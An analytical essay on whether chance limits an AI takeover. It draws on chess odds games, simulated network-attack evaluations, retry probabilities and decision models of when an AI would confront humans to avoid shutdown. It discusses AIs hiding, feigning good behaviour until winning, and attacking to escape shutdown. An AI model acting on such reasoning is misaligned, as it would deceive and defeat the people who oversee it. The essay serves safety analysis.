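When the chess engine Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won about 90% of games. Results were about even when it played without two bishops, and when it played without a rook, titotal needed some 50 games to win once. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster, who cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that at some level of disadvantage no intelligence is enough. An AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armies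 while still relying on humans for electricity. titotal acknowledged that the experiment cannot show what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in a real conflict, where secrecy, betrayal and new technology favour the cleverer side.

Chess has no built-in randomness, so the experiment is mainly about resources. It is relevant to luck because noise matters most when the overall advantage is small, and a brilliant AI with few resources might have only a small one.

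Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Human experts set traps when they are far behind, but Stockfish doesn't, because it plays as if the other player will find the best replies. According to one reader, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura reached a rating of 2500 on a chess website while deliberately sacrificing his queen in every game.

Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions playing without a queen improved as they examined more positions per move, up to about 800. Beyond that they began to play like ordinary engines, which do worse at this handicap. A search method designed to avoid this problem gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

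The table shows how the handicap versions have done. Larry Kaufman reported the games against Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Draws count as half a win.

| Leela's missing pieces | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
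| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly the same | 75% |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | International masters and a grandmaster | 3 minutes | 86% |

These results contradict some confident predictions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that losing its queen would lower the program AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. Kaufman estimated that by March 2025 a player needed a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even with Leela at that handicap, in games of about five minutes a side.

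Extra time helps only the human, because Leela always plays quickly. Leela's results without a rook correspond to a rating of 2909 in very short games and 2321 in long ones. In the long games, humans won only when they scored at least 97% on the website's measure of accuracy. One reader of titotal's post noted that chess denies a fast AI its advantage in speed, because each side must wait for the other to move. In a real conflict, an AI might make a thousand moves for each human one. The results with Leela suggest that a fast conflict would favor the AI and a slow one would favor people.

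Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which covers Leela's games on the website Lichess, suggests that people who start winning may soon stop or choose a harder setting. People also tend to copy Leela's fast play. The games in Jerusalem, where players competed for prize money, are better evidence.

Even the chess engine Leela can lose if its handicap is large enough. A near-beginner beat it on the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces, Leela had few possible moves, and the player could check each one for danger. Leela's developers could learn from a vast number of human games, and its handicap versions have played more than a million. An AI planning a takeover would also know a great deal about human behaviour, but it could not practise the whole conflict.

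### Waiting for better odds

Several of titotal's critics rejected the premise that people would discover the AI while it was weak. One argued that a clever agent with few resources would make alliances, hide and gather strength in secret, so a scenario where it fights openly while weak assumes that it plays worse than a human would. Another expected any capable AI to behave well until it was already winning. States similarly tend to avoid wars they expect to lose.

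Waiting would reduce the role of luck, because the AI would begin the conflict with a larger advantage. But while it waited, its developers might discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer system. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with human aims, before it was in control. An AI that expected to be caught might have to act while its odds were still poor.

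### Attempts that can fail cheaply

Luck is a much weaker protection when one success is enough and failures have minor consequences. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one test, the model, made by the AI company Anthropic, attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps.

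If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Ten runs are too few to estimate the 30% success rate precisely. A true rate of 7% would be barely compatible with the result, and ten attempts would then have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. The rate also changes as models improve. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

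Real attempts may be far from independent. Suppose half of all networks have a weakness that lets each attempt succeed 60% of the time, and the other half have none that the model can find. The average success rate is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts on the same network succeeds is only about 50%, because repeated attempts don't help against the secure half. Copies of one AI model would also tend to make the same mistakes. Attacking ten unrelated networks would avoid much of this problem, if breaking into any one of them were enough.

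Nor are real attempts free. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real network, a failed attempt might lead the defenders to repair the weakness or shut the attacker out. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign. The attacker then gets a second attempt only if the first fails and the defenders do not stop the campaign, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance of success within ten attempts is

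0.3 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ... + 0.63⁹) ≈ 80%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases, including twenty attempts that each have only a 5% chance.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Ten attempts at 30% | Twenty attempts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 33% |
| 20% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 5% |

If failure carries no penalty, even an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt is more likely than not to succeed eventually. A 10% chance of being detected and stopped after each failure roughly halves this attacker's overall chance of success, but reduces the stronger attacker's by only about a sixth.

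Tests on real systems suggest more modest abilities than the simulated network did. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but had left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult category. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is reassuring about the model's release, but it shows little about what an AI could achieve if it were itself trying to do harm.

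Breaking into a network falls far short of taking control of a country, because defenders can often undo the damage. One LessWrong reader argued that human institutions would be easy to topple and cited Operation Bernhard, the German scheme to forge British banknotes during the Second World War. Another replied that the authorities could have used bank and tax records to restore people's fortunes and then issued a more secure note. If defenders can repair the damage, one lucky success doesn't settle the conflict. The attacker may need to win several rounds, which favours whichever side is better over the long run.

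### What the AI has to lose

A low enough ceiling on the win probability might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that disempowering humanity would bring an AI expected losses as well as gains, and that we should not expect it to try if the losses were greater.

Suppose an agent values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and the present situation at 0.6. An attempt that succeeds with probability w is worth

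w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

so the agent makes the attempt only if w exceeds 0.6. If noise limits w to 55%, no amount of extra intelligence will make an attempt worthwhile. A limit of 80% would not deter the agent once it was strong enough to exceed 60%. If it valued the present at only 0.05, neither limit would deter it.

Cheap failure lowers the threshold as well. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with something worth F instead of 0, the threshold becomes

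w > (0.6 − F) / (1 − F)

For F = 0.5, the threshold is only 20%. If failure leaves the agent no worse off, so that F = 0.6, any chance of success is worth taking. Retries also weaken deterrence. When F = 0, the threshold is 60%, so a 50% limit on the chance of success per attempt deters an agent that can try only once. Two independent attempts would give it a 75% chance, which is above the threshold.

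The value of the present depends partly on what the AI expects people to do. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an agent earns a reward r at each step, values later rewards less than earlier ones, and faces a fixed chance s that humans shut it down at each step. It can also confront humans, at a one-off cost C. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the value of carrying on peacefully is

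r + γ(1 − s)r + γ²(1 − s)²r + ... = r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.99. If victory removes the risk of shutdown, it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose also that defeat ends all rewards and that conflict reduces the agent's total reward by C whether it wins or loses. The agent then confronts humans only if 100w − C exceeds the value of carrying on without conflict.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of carrying on | Win probability needed, C = 0 | Win probability needed, C = 10 |
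|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% | 27% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% | 15% |

An AI that expects people to leave it alone needs to be almost certain of winning before it starts a conflict, but one that expects to be shut down soon will gamble on a small chance. Noise that limits its odds of winning to 80% or even 30% would not deter it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how this could become a security dilemma, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down, and each side's precautions give the other more reason to act first. A promise not to shut the AI down would help only if the AI believed it, which resembles Fearon's explanation of why states sometimes fight when they could settle.

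The calculation also assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An overconfident system might attack with a 20% chance of winning because it believed it had 70%, just as governments start wars they go on to lose. Noise would probably defeat such an attack, but it would not prevent the damage. An agent whose aims include not harming people might not attack even if it were certain to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calls an agent aligned if harming humans or seizing power without authority would drastically reduce its own reward.

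Deterrence has to work on every AI system that could start a conflict, not just a typical one. An agent that valued the present 4% as much as victory would accept a 5% chance of winning. If twenty such systems each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Copies of a single model would probably share weaknesses, so their combined chance would be lower, but twenty systems from different developers might come closer to 64%.
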